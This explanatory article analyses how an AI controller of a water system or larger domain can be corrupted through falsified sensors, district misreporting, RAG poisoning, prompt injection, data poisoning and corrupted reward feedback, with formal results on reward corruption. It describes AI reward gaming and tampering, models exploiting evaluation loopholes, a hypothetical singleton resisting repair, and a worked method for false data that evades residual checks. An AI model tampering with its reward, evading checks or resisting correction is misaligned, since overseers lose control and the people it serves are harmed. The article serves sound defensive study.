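# How a centralised AI controller can be corrupted through its inputs, training or objectives

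## What is a centralised AI controller, and where can it be corrupted?

A centralised AI controller is an artificial intelligence (AI) system with the authority and means to make and carry out decisions for a whole domain, such as a water utility, a state function like tax collection or, at the extreme, the world. A controller is corrupted when what it believes, has learned or pursues changes in a way that its legitimate overseers did not authorise and would reject. It believes something only in the sense that its calculations rely on it, and it pursues whatever those calculations rank highest.

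No AI controller governs a society today, though AI systems run a few water plants. The concepts for analysing how such a controller could be corrupted therefore come from theory and computer security research. The working examples come from single plants, and their lessons may not apply to a ministry, let alone a government.

### From a water plant to a singleton

An AI controller, unlike an adviser, has the authority to act on its own decisions. In August 2024, SK ecoplant, a South Korean company that operates wastewater plants and incinerators, announced that its AI would start choosing operating methods and carrying them out without an operator (The Asia Business Daily, *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*). Previously, the AI had only suggested methods to staff. A controller and an adviser can use much the same sensors and software, but an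 operator who receives bad advice has a chance to question it before acting on it.

The Hwaseong plant of K-water, South Korea's public water corporation, is at the small end of the range. According to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, the system makes real-time decisions for all eight purification processes. K-water finished the pilot in April 2022 and planned to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024. It credits the AI with savings of more than 4% on chemicals and similar costs and more than 5% on electricity. Leaders of the American Water Works Association visited in November 2025, and AWWA (2025) described an AI that runs the inlet valves, chemical dosing, filtration and energy use. According to a summary from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, the plant has a capacity of 260,000 cubic metres a day and still has a staff of 25, with minimal human involvement in the dosing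 rates. More such plants are on the way, including one in Busan. Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026) announced the launch of that project, which includes autonomous operation.

Security agencies are warier. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the American and Australian cyber agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner bodies tell owners of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They warn that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

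A controller for a whole state function would sit in the middle of the range. There are few if any examples, although Albania has given an AI system the title of minister. The far end is hypothetical. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Among other powers, this agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. The concept is much wider than AI. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a universal moral code that enforced itself. It could also contain many different independent agents with their own goals.

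An AI controller would therefore be a singleton only if its domain were the world and it had no rival. Engineers can switch off and repair a plant controller, but a corrupted singleton could treat the repair as a threat and use the first power on Bostrom's list to prevent it. This risk is one consideration in the dispute over whether a single controller is safer than many. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some type, though he calls the question open.

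### The decision loop

Suppose one hundred districts in a dry region share a system of reservoirs. Each week a controller decides how much water every district receives, and it opens and closes the valves itself. Its inputs, meaning anything it reads while in service, are gauge readings of levels and flows, and reports from district offices on their population, crops, leaks and needs. An elected water board oversees the controller and has set its objective, which is to give every district the same fraction of what it needs. If each district needs 10 units this week and the reservoirs can spare 900, the controller should give each district 9.

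The controller reaches that answer in four steps.

1. Gauges take readings and district offices send in reports.
2. The controller combines readings and reports into an estimate of the state of the region. It has to infer part of this, since no gauge measures need.
3. The objective ranks the possible allocations. An equal 90% for everyone comes out on top.
4. The controller moves the valves, the region changes, and the next week's measurements record the result.

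K-water describes nearly the same sequence at Hwaseong. Sensors measure water quantity and quality, the data go to the plant's supervisory system, a model calculates the control values, and the AI turns pumps on and off.

Because the fourth step leads back to the first, a mistake can produce data that seems to confirm it. A district that receives too little water for a season will plant less. Its measured use then falls, and the controller's low estimate of its need looks correct.

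*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a loop of this type in symbols. The world has a state S. The system receives an observation O(S; Θᴼ), where the parameter Θᴼ describes how the readings relate to the facts. In the water case, Θᴼ covers how gauges and district offices turn real levels and needs into numbers. The system acts, the state changes, and the system receives a score, called a reward. The reward depends on what the system has observed and on a second parameter, Θᴿ, which determines what earns points.

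The notation distinguishes two failures that can occur even when the controller calculates everything correctly. A shift in Θᴼ alone gives the controller a false picture of the region, and a shift in Θᴿ alone changes its goal. A third element, the learned rule that leads from observations to actions, lies largely outside their analysis, which concentrates on the reward process.

### The training that comes first

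Engineers usually produce that rule through deep learning rather than writing it by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that data pass through layers of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength called a weight. When the network makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, but the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, so an auditor cannot simply read the weights like a rulebook.

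At Hwaseong the model learned from three years of data. A controller that also had to interpret written reports would probably use a large language model, a system that learns from and produces text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes how such a model is trained. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which for the water controller might be past allocations that the board approved.

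In the next stage of training, people compare pairs of outputs, and a second model learns their preferences from these comparisons. Developers then train the language model to get high scores from the second model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback; reinforcement learning in general means learning to collect reward. The score a system receives is its observed reward. This can differ from its true reward (what Everitt and colleagues call the intended reward), which is how good the outcome really is.

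Written instructions come last and don't change the model's weights. A developer describes the model's job in a standing text, called the system prompt, which is placed before everything else the model reads. The board's rule about equal fractions could be part of the system prompt.

### Three places of corruption

Corruption can take hold in the controller's inputs, its training or its objective.

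| Place | What changes | Example in the water system |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What the controller believes | District 7 reports a need of 20 units when it needs 10 |
| Training | What the controller has learned | False records from earlier years teach the controller to double its estimate for District 7 |
| Objective | What the controller pursues | Someone rewrites the instruction so that each unit of need in District 7 counts twice |

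All three examples end in the same allocation. The controller counts 1,010 units of need instead of 1,000 and shares out 900, or 89.1% of the counted need. District 7 receives 17.8 units, and each of the other 99 districts drops from 9 units to about 8.9, a loss of 1%. An inspector who watched only the valves could not tell which of the three had happened, but each needs a different repair. Someone must correct a report in the first case, retrain a model in the second, and restore a text in the third.

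Even much smaller systems can be corrupted through two input channels, sensor data and documents. *ConfGuard* (2026) models an AI agent (a system that takes actions rather than only answering questions) that schedules machine maintenance. An attacker may control either channel or both, and may want to suppress a needed repair or trigger an unnecessary one. An attacker who achieves neither can still force the agent to pass its decisions to a human, which stops its useful work. Gauges and district reports correspond to these two channels. An attacker can also mislead a system without sending false messages. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) includes attackers who suppress, replay or selectively deliver messages between agents.

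Attacks on training are generally called data poisoning. The attacker places material in the training data to make the trained model behave as they want. One possible result is a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues treat the distinction between attacks during training and attacks on a deployed model as a major division of the field. The distinction matters in practice because a false report does its damage in the week the controller reads it, but what the model learned from poisoned data stays in its weights even after all the reports are honest.

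An attack may enter a controller through one part and affect another. Language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, so a controller can treat a sentence in a district report as an order. That sentence enters as an input but can change the controller's objectives. Feedback belongs to both training and objectives, since it is the part of training from which a controller learns what counts as good. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sorts attacks on AI agents into eight classes. It separates the manipulation of goals and plans from backdoors, the poisoning of an agent's stored memory and the ordinary hijacking of instructions, but a single attack on a real system could involve several of these.

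It is hard to say how often any of this happens outside the laboratory. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) contrasts the extensive academic literature on the security of AI and AI agents with the relatively few documented operational incidents. The low number may mean that attacks are rare or that they are poorly reported.

### What does not count as corruption

Every gauge is slightly wrong. Random error of the expected size counts only as error, because the controller's estimate can allow for it and the mistakes tend to cancel over time. Everitt and colleagues define input tampering in a way that provides a usable test. They accept some variation in how readings relate to facts, and tampering begins where an agent pushes that relationship beyond its intended range. The same test works whoever or whatever does the pushing. A gauge that reads 2% high one day and 2% low the next is within its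 intended range, while one that silt has fixed at 15% too high is outside it.

A goal that was wrong from the start is a different problem from corruption. Suppose the board had told the controller to minimise complaints. Water would flow to the districts that complain loudest, and the result could be worse than anything in the table, but nobody would have changed anything, and there would be no sound earlier version to restore. Vassilev and colleagues likewise exclude from their taxonomy design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, and Everitt and colleagues separate tampering with the reward process from "gaming", in which a system exploits a badly written reward. The two problems can overlap, however. Everitt and colleagues class faking a reward function's inputs as a form of gaming, and a controller rewarded for few complaints could increase its reward by discarding complaints.

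Use by a legitimate owner, however harmful, also falls outside the definition. If the board lawfully votes to starve a district it dislikes, a controller that obeys is working as its overseers intend. If the chairman enters the same instruction without the legally required vote, he has corrupted the objective. Because the edit is identical in both cases, inspecting the software cannot show whether it was authorised. Someone must therefore decide beforehand who the overseers are and how they may change the controller's instructions.

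### Who might corrupt a controller

- Outsiders, such as criminals or hostile states. They can send false inputs, and they can reach a model before it enters service, because developers collect training data from public sources. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that the attacker might itself be an autonomous AI system.
- Insiders: operators, engineers, suppliers, members of the board. They are fewer, but some of them can touch the weights and the instructions directly.
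- The people whom the controller governs. District offices write the reports, so they need not break into anything, and each gains water by exaggerating. In most computer systems the attacker is an exception. Here all 100 districts have a motive.
- The controller itself. Everitt and colleagues give two conditions under which a system has an incentive to bring something about: it is able to do so, and doing so raises its observed reward. Tampering with its own reward process can meet both. One of their invented examples is a self-driving car that finds a fault in its satellite receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving. They thought that the systems of their day mostly lacked the ability for serious tampering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with evidence up to December 2025, still judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control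 altogether, but found that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often.
- Nobody. Silt blocks a gauge, or a clerk loads the wrong year's records into the training data. CISA and ASD's ACSC write of "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning", and they also warn of drift, in which a model grows less accurate as conditions move away from those in its training data.

Security research usually assumes an adversary. Vassilev and colleagues, for instance, define a violation of integrity as deliberate interference that makes a system serve the attacker's ends. In a plainer sense, integrity means that data, weights and instructions have undergone no unauthorised change, and this can fail without an attacker. The 99 districts lose as much water when a gauge silts up as they would if someone forged a report.

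## How can false information mislead a controller that works as designed?

A controller with intact weights, approved instructions and correct arithmetic can still send water to the wrong place, because it acts on an estimate of the region and other people supply much of the information in that estimate. Someone can alter its measurements, and the districts it governs can misreport their needs. Strangers can publish misleading web pages for it to find, and anyone who writes a document it will read can hide an instruction inside.

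These routes require very different amounts of access. An attacker must reach a gauge, or the line that carries its readings, to alter it. The district offices already have access, and anyone can publish a web page without permission. The evidence is also uneven, coming from simulations of power grids, a theorem about voting, a Soviet fraud, tests on chatbots and two military mistakes.

### Falsified measurements

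Engineers expect gauges to fail, so control systems compare readings with one another. In a reservoir, for example, any water that flows in and doesn't flow out must add to the stored volume. The readings agree if they show 100 units flowing in during a week, 90 flowing out, and the stored volume growing by 10.

Now an attacker changes the inflow reading to 80. The controller subtracts the outflow of 90 and calculates a change of −10, but the level gauge still shows +10. The two figures differ by 20, so at least one reading must be wrong, and the controller can raise an alarm. If the attacker also changes the level reading to −10, the readings agree and there is no alarm. The controller then treats a filling reservoir as a draining one.

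Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, analysed this weakness in power grids, extending a paper that they had presented in 2009. A grid's control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know, so its software works out the missing quantities from the meters it has. Engineers call this state estimation. In the simplest model,

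z = Hx + e

where x is the list of unknown quantities, z is the list of meter readings, e is the meters' error and the matrix H holds the physics that connects the two lists. The software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the gap between the readings that came in and the readings that the estimate implies. A residual above a set threshold means that some meter is probably wrong.

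This test rests on the assumption that false readings will contradict true ones. Suppose, however, that an attacker who knows H wants to shift the estimate by an amount c, and adds Hc to the readings. That is exactly how the readings would have changed if the real grid had shifted by c. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the test has nothing to detect.

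The reservoir is a smaller example of the same problem. It has two unknowns, inflow and outflow, but three readings, because the change in storage must equal inflow minus outflow. To make inflow look 20 lower without a contradiction, the attacker has to lower both the inflow and storage-change readings by 20, as in the example. When he altered only the inflow reading, the best estimate was an inflow of 86.7 and an outflow of 83.3. The attack was detected because this estimate missed each of the three readings by 6.7.

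An attacker may not need to control many meters. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on standard test grids, the largest of which had 1,122 meters. On that grid, the attacker needed 10 meters in most cases to give one chosen quantity a chosen false value. They also simulated a looser attack, which hides extra error inside the small misfit that every system has to tolerate. This attack could still distort the estimate when the attacker could not make the false readings perfectly consistent.

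The attack is hard to carry out. The attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes often with maintenance and breakdowns. Power companies normally keep this information inside their control centres. He must also tamper with protected meters or readings on their way to the centre. The simulations used a linear approximation of power flow that becomes less accurate on large grids, so the effect there may be smaller. Liu and colleagues add that experienced operators may notice something odd that the software missed. A controller that carries out its own decisions has no such operator, and an insider at the water board would already know the layout.

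Still, false readings are consistent only with the instruments that the attacker controls. Suppose the water controller reacts to the imaginary shortage by cutting the outflow to 80. The real reservoir then gains 20 units a week, while the falsified gauge has to show no change. Including the first week, the gap between the real and reported volumes grows by 20 units a week and reaches 200 after ten weeks, which anyone could detect by measuring the water at the dam with a pole.

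### Misreporting by the governed

No gauge measures how much water a district needs, so the controller has to rely on what the districts report. Suppose a drought leaves 800 units of water for the 100 districts, which need 10 each, and the controller divides it in proportion to reported need. If every district reports honestly, each gets 8. The table shows what happens when some exaggerate.

| Reports | A district that reports 10 gets | A district that reports 15 gets |
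|---|---|---|
| All report 10 | 8.0 | – |
| One reports 15, the rest 10 | 7.96 | 11.9 |
| One reports 10, the rest 15 | 5.4 | 8.03 |
| All report 15 | – | 8.0 |

If only one district exaggerates, it gains almost 4 units, while the others lose 0.04 each, a loss they would hardly notice. The honest district in the third row loses a third of its water. So a district gets more water by reporting 15 than by reporting 10, whatever the others do.

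The exaggeration doesn't stop at 15. A district that wants exactly the 10 units it needs has to report about 25% more than the others, whatever they report. All 100 districts can work this out, so their reports climb to the highest figure the controller will accept. Each district then gets 8 units again, so the exaggerations may appear to have cancelled out.

But the reports no longer show how much each district needs. Suppose that crops fail in District 7 and its actual need rises to 14 units. With honest reports, it would get 11.2 units, the same 80% of its need as every other district. When every district already reports the maximum, District 7 cannot report a higher need. It gets 8 units, or 57% of its need, so the controller misses its objective even though it follows its formula correctly.

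There is a well-known limit to how far a better formula can keep the districts honest. It is easiest to see when the controller has to choose one plan for the whole region. Suppose it must place a new dam in the north, the east or the west, and picks the site that the most districts rank first. The north is the first choice of 45 districts, the east of 40 and the west of 15, and those 15 rank the east second. If every district is honest, the north wins. If the 15 that prefer the west claim to prefer the east, the east wins with 55, and they get their second choice instead of their last.

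Allan Gibbard, in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite, in *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's Conditions* (1975), proved independently that changing the voting rule cannot remove the problem in general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that turns people's rankings into a single winner, provided that:

- at least three options can win
- people may hold any ranking of the options
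- the rule doesn't use chance.

If no one can ever gain by misstating their ranking under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one participant's favourite always wins.

The theorem does not apply to every voting method. A majority vote between two options gives nobody a reason to lie. Neither does drawing a district at random and building its favourite dam, though few boards would accept that. Where the theorem does apply, it proves only that in some situation a voter gains by lying. The western districts had to know roughly how the others would vote, whereas in the drought a district can gain from exaggerating without knowing anything about the others.

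The theorem also doesn't apply to dividing water if each district has an ideal amount and likes an allocation less the further it is from that amount. In that case, the controller can use the "uniform rule", which gives every district what it asks for up to a common cap. The controller sets the cap so that the water just runs out. In the drought the cap is 8, so a district that reports 15 still gets 8. Yves Sprumont proved in 1991 that, for preferences like these, this is the only rule that wastes nothing, treats the districts alike and never rewards a lie.

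The uniform rule, however, equalises amounts, while the board wanted equal fractions of need. District 7, with its failed crops, would get 8 units like everyone else, even if the controller knew that its claim was true. The rule also stops working if districts can store or sell what they don't need, since they would then always want more. A board that insists on equal fractions has to check claims of need in another way, such as through audits.

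Central planners faced this problem long before AI. In the cotton affair of the 1970s and early 1980s, officials in Soviet Uzbekistan reported cotton that nobody had grown. Moscow set high targets and paid for whatever harvest the republic reported. Here the districts exaggerated output instead of need, but the incentive was similar. Each level of the administration gained from a larger number and depended on the level below for its figures.

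The fraud should have been discovered when the invented cotton did not reach the mills, but Soviet investigators found that officials had bribed people further along the supply chain to sign for it. The signed receipts made the recorded deliveries match the reported harvest, so they served the same purpose as the second altered gauge at the reservoir. Investigators estimated that officials had invented millions of tonnes of cotton and that the state had paid billions of roubles for it. These estimates call for some caution, because critics accused the lead investigators of forcing confessions, and Uzbekistan pardoned many of the convicted after independence. The case still shows that a planner can receive false figures for years when everyone who supplies them benefits, and faster calculation in Moscow would not have helped.

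### Text planted for AI systems to read

A controller may also use sources beyond its own gauges and district offices, for example by searching the web for crop prices or news of burst pipes to forecast demand. Many chatbots already retrieve web pages when a user asks a question and base the answer partly on them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *AI Manipulation*, Miller calls planting or doctoring the pages that such systems retrieve "RAG poisoning". Unlike an attack on training data, RAG poisoning leaves the model unchanged, and the false page can take effect as soon as a search finds it.

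The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites and social media accounts that republish pro-Russian propaganda. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* argues that the network may be trying to get its claims into large language models. The researchers who wrote it coined the phrase "LLM grooming" for this practice. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in 33% of their answers to relevant questions.

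NewsGuard's figure measures only the share of answers that repeated a claim when the question was about that claim, though it became a headline about Russian success. It doesn't measure the share of everyday answers affected or show why the network published the pages. By November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) was asking whether Russia was really grooming AI or whether the public was in a moral panic.

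The British think tank Demos published a larger test, *GEO for Geopolitics*, in July 2026. It took 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. According to Jauns.lv's *Krievija mērķtiecīgi “indē” mākslīgo intelektu*, a Latvian account of the study, Yevgeny Prigozhin, then head of the Wagner mercenary group, created the foundation in 2021, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. Demos wrote questions about the claims in English, German and French and asked them of models from five companies. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) gives the total as 3,000 answers.

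About 52% of the answers rejected or rebutted the claim. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without warning that the source was under sanctions as an instrument of foreign influence. The remaining 16.6% could serve the propaganda, either by endorsing the foundation's material or by treating it as a normal part of the debate. In one of these, Mistral Small 3.2 cited the foundation while describing a possible link between Ukraine's power shortages, cryptocurrency mining and people close to President Zelensky. That model and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, which was also tested, were small and over a year old when Demos published, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems.

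flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* accepts the one-in-six figure but disputes the explanation. It objects that Demos asked leading questions about invented stories, and that the answers cannot show that Russia built the sites with AI models in mind. The objection about purpose seems right, since a propaganda site written for human readers would turn up in the same searches. But a false page does much the same harm to a controller whoever it was written for.

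There is better evidence that some people write for machines. Companies now sell "generative engine optimisation", which aims to make AI systems more likely to find and cite a client's material. Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, counts more than 50 such firms and cites a market of about $1 billion in 2025. Most of this is marketing. Euronews (2026) quotes Miller as denying that the research shows these firms waging information warfare for states. He worries that they are developing skills that others could use.

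At least one government has paid for something close to this. In September 2025 Clock Tower X, an American firm, registered in the US as a foreign agent for work on behalf of Israel. The services listed in its filing included websites and content intended to affect how GPT chatbots frame their answers. This is much firmer evidence of intent than anything public about the Pravda network, because the firm stated the purpose in a legal disclosure. But the filing only describes planned work, so it doesn't show whether any chatbot's answers changed.

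Whether planted text misleads a model seems to depend heavily on how much else there is to read on the subject. Researchers call a subject with little reliable coverage a data void. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) describes a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such subjects. Each model gave 128 relevant answers, and about 70% of them repeated contested or false claims from sites that the Kremlin directs or that share its positions. The test was deliberately hard, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary questions. But Claude Sonnet 5, a recent model, did no better than Mistral Large.

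The wording of a question can also affect which sources a chatbot cites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources that ISD attributes to the Russian state, and questions slanted in Russia's favour were more likely to produce these citations. Citing a source is a weaker failure than treating its claims as true, so this figure isn't comparable with GDI's 70% or Demos's one in six.

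Breaking news can create a data void overnight. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. These tools, which many people use to check such claims, did so within two weeks of the video's appearance.

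A controller would often work in data voids. Thousands of pages cover the war in Ukraine, but only two or three may cover the pipes in District 7, and the district office may have written all of those. The controller's overseers can restrict it to known sources instead of the open web, but it would then miss whatever those sources leave out.

### Instructions hidden in data

False reports and planted pages mislead the controller about the facts, but a document can also contain a command. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text where a language model will read it, and the model follows that text as though its developer or user had written it. The attack works because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The model has learned to give some parts of the text more weight than others, but nothing in how it is built forces it to treat a report only as information.

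An instruction in a report can do more damage than a false figure. If District 7 falsely reports that it needs 20 units, the controller has one wrong number, which it can compare with last year's figure or the district's population. But if the controller obeys an instruction in the report, the effect can extend to anything the controller is able to do, such as ignoring other districts' reports, passing on confidential records or opening a valve.

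Researchers have demonstrated the attack on widely used consumer products. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication on US government contracting, mentions one experiment in which ChatGPT leaked personal data from a Google Drive account and another in which researchers took over a smart home system. In the attacks it describes, the hidden text was in a document, an image or other outside content, so the attacker never had to log in to the system. A plant controller would be open to this form of the attack if it read written reports, but not if it read only numbers from gauges.

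Developers train models to ignore such instructions, which helps but hasn't solved the problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which commands hidden in a web form reach a database. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. Current language models have no equivalent separation, and the centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the same way. OpenAI wrote in the same month that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams aimed at people. The practical question in 2026 is therefore how much a system can do when an injection succeeds.

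Even a low success rate is a risk when a controller reads thousands of reports. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 attempts to mislead it succeeds, and that attempts are independent. A single district that tries once a week has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in a year. If all 100 districts try every week, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Real attackers would probably do better, since they could change their wording after each failure.

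### Military decisions from mixed sources

Military intelligence is exposed to several of these routes. Armed forces now use AI systems that gather information from many sources to support decisions, including what to attack. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that such systems tend to work better with more data, which creates pressure to combine secret material with commercial and public information. Adding these sources also makes the systems easier to mislead. An adversary who could never alter a spy satellite's images may be able to publish a false shipping notice, and a conclusion drawn from both can look as reliable as one drawn from the images alone.

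The article's example is a Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Many other outlets ran the story, but they were repeating CNN's account, which relied on unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

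Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* relays an account in which an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked at the intelligence more closely and found out how the analyst had produced it.

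Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone deceived the chatbot. One of CNN's sources called the mistake a hallucination, the usual term for a confident false statement that a model produces by itself. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, so outsiders can't trace the error to a particular source. The case therefore supports the warning about mixed sources only indirectly, by showing how far a false conclusion can spread.

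The second use of AI probably helped the false claim spread. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in the standard format. A planted falsehood would have gained the same credibility from that format. People had time between the report and the operation to ask where the claim came from, which prevented the boarding. A controller that acts on its own conclusions would have to check the source itself.

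Outdated information can be as dangerous as false information. In late February 2026, a US strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. US records, which no one had falsified, still listed the building as a naval facility. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database.

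## Can a controller learn the right objective from feedback that may be false?

False reports and outdated records give a controller a wrong picture of the facts. If the controller learns its objective from feedback, false feedback can also lead it to pursue the wrong thing. Suppose the water board cannot write down what a good allocation is, so it lets the controller learn from a satisfaction score that the district offices send in every week. The controller then observes only the score, not how well the districts are doing.

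Most of what researchers know about this problem comes from theorems and small simulated worlds. Recent evidence that real systems pursue their own scores comes mostly from language models working on programming and security tasks.

### True and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the problem a precise form. In their model an agent moves between states. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent receives only an observed reward:

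R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

Here C is the corruption function. It leaves the true reward unchanged in an honest state, but can change it to any other number in a corrupt state.

For the water controller, each state is one of ten operating plans for the reservoirs. Plan 6 supplies the district offices and leaves the farms dry. Because the offices enter the score, plan 6 has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Unlike random error, this error has the same sign every week, so more data only increases the controller's confidence in the false reward.

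The model is the same whether the score is wrong because a program has a bug, someone deceived a supervisor, or the agent took control of the score itself. "Corrupt" is also broader here than in the definition of a corrupted controller, since it includes a scoring rule that was wrong from the start. In 2016, for example, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game. The agent circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, earning a high score while losing every race.

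Regret is the measure of failure in this model. A policy is the complete rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and its regret is the true reward the best policy would have collected minus the true reward it collected. If the best plan has a true reward of 0.9 and the controller runs plan 6 all year, its regret is 0.9 a week, or 46.8 after 52 weeks. A policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret across all the worlds its designers consider possible.

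### Two worlds with the same scores

Suppose the controller has only two plans, A and B, and they always receive the same scores. This could happen in two worlds.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 1 | 0 |
| True reward in the honest world | 1 | 0 |
| True reward in the mirror world | 0 | 1 |

If the controller runs plan A for a fraction p of the weeks, its average weekly regret is 1 − p in the honest world and p in the mirror world, so it is at least ½ in one of them. Reacting to the scores does not help, because the scores are the same in both worlds and the controller would react in the same way.

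Everitt and colleagues proved the general result by building a mirror for every world. They replace each true reward r with 1 − r, and adjust the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. In t weeks, any policy collects true rewards in the two worlds that add up to t, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, then for any policy π:

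worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy

Even the best possible learner can therefore at most halve the worst learner's worst-case regret. With more plans, the possible reduction can be smaller. If only one plan in ten is any good and all ten receive the same score, any policy must spend at most a tenth of its time on at least one of them. If that plan is the good one, the policy's regret is at least 0.9 a week.

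Learning from feedback can still work despite this "no free lunch" theorem, because people usually know something about where their feedback comes from. The controller cannot get that knowledge from the scores alone, so its designers have to supply it.

### Why a limit on corruption is not enough

Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that designers have made sure some states, the safe ones, are not corrupt, and that at most q of the remaining states are corrupt. The board could make a plan safe by auditing every district while the plan is running. Assuming instead that observed rewards are always nearly right fails in cases like the boat race, where the score was high and the true reward was zero.

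Even with a limit on corruption, two natural kinds of agent can fail badly. One maximises observed reward. The other is a Bayesian agent that tries to maximise true reward. It gives each possible world a probability and updates these probabilities as it observes rewards. It might seem much safer because it treats observed reward only as evidence.

Suppose plans 1 to 10 receive scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. No plan is known to be safe, and at most two are corrupt. After trying them all, the Bayesian controller settles on plan 10, which has the highest score. That is the right choice if every score is accurate. But the controller would see the same scores if the true rewards of plans 1 and 10 were swapped, which is possible because it requires only two corrupt plans. The controller would then run the worst plan forever, with a regret of 0.9 a week, and no later score would reveal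 the mistake.

The long-run regret of both agents can reach 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. The proof requires q to be at least two. The result holds even in an easy environment, where the agent can never get trapped, can stay in any state and has many good states to choose from. For the Bayesian agent, the theorem also requires starting probabilities that lead it to favour one state after it has seen them all, as nearly all starting probabilities do.

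This describes the worst case, and a Bayesian agent with accurate starting probabilities would do well on average. That is a good defence against accidents, but a weaker one against district offices that can choose which score to inflate, because they would inflate the score of the plan they want the controller to run.

### Judging a plan from outside it

A better remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the controller learn about a state while it is in a different one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the controller learns the score of plan 6 only while plan 6 is running, which is when the offices have a reason to inflate it. With decoupled feedback, while plan 2 is running, the board could ask people in the districts how they fared under plan 6.

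In the formal version, an agent in state s receives an evaluation of some randomly chosen state s′, which may be blank. A corrupt state can spoil any evaluation that the agent receives there, but not the evaluations it receives elsewhere. There are again some safe states, and at most q corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues proved that some policy learns the true reward of every state in a finite expected time if the agent can get from any state to any other, and if for every state s′ at least one of these conditions holds:

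- the agent can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state
- the agent can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

Suppose there are no safe states and q = 1, so "more than 2q" means at least three. The controller receives an evaluation of plan 6 while running each of plans 6, 2 and 9, and the evaluations are 1, 0 and 0. At most one of them can be wrong, so plan 6's true reward is 0. If the controller had only the evaluations from running plans 6 and 2, it would have a 1 and a 0 and could not tell which was right.

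Two evaluations are enough if they agree, since both would have to be corrupt for the shared answer to be wrong. But the controller cannot count on agreement, so the guarantee requires three evaluations, or five for q = 2. Voting among sensors relies on the same arithmetic.

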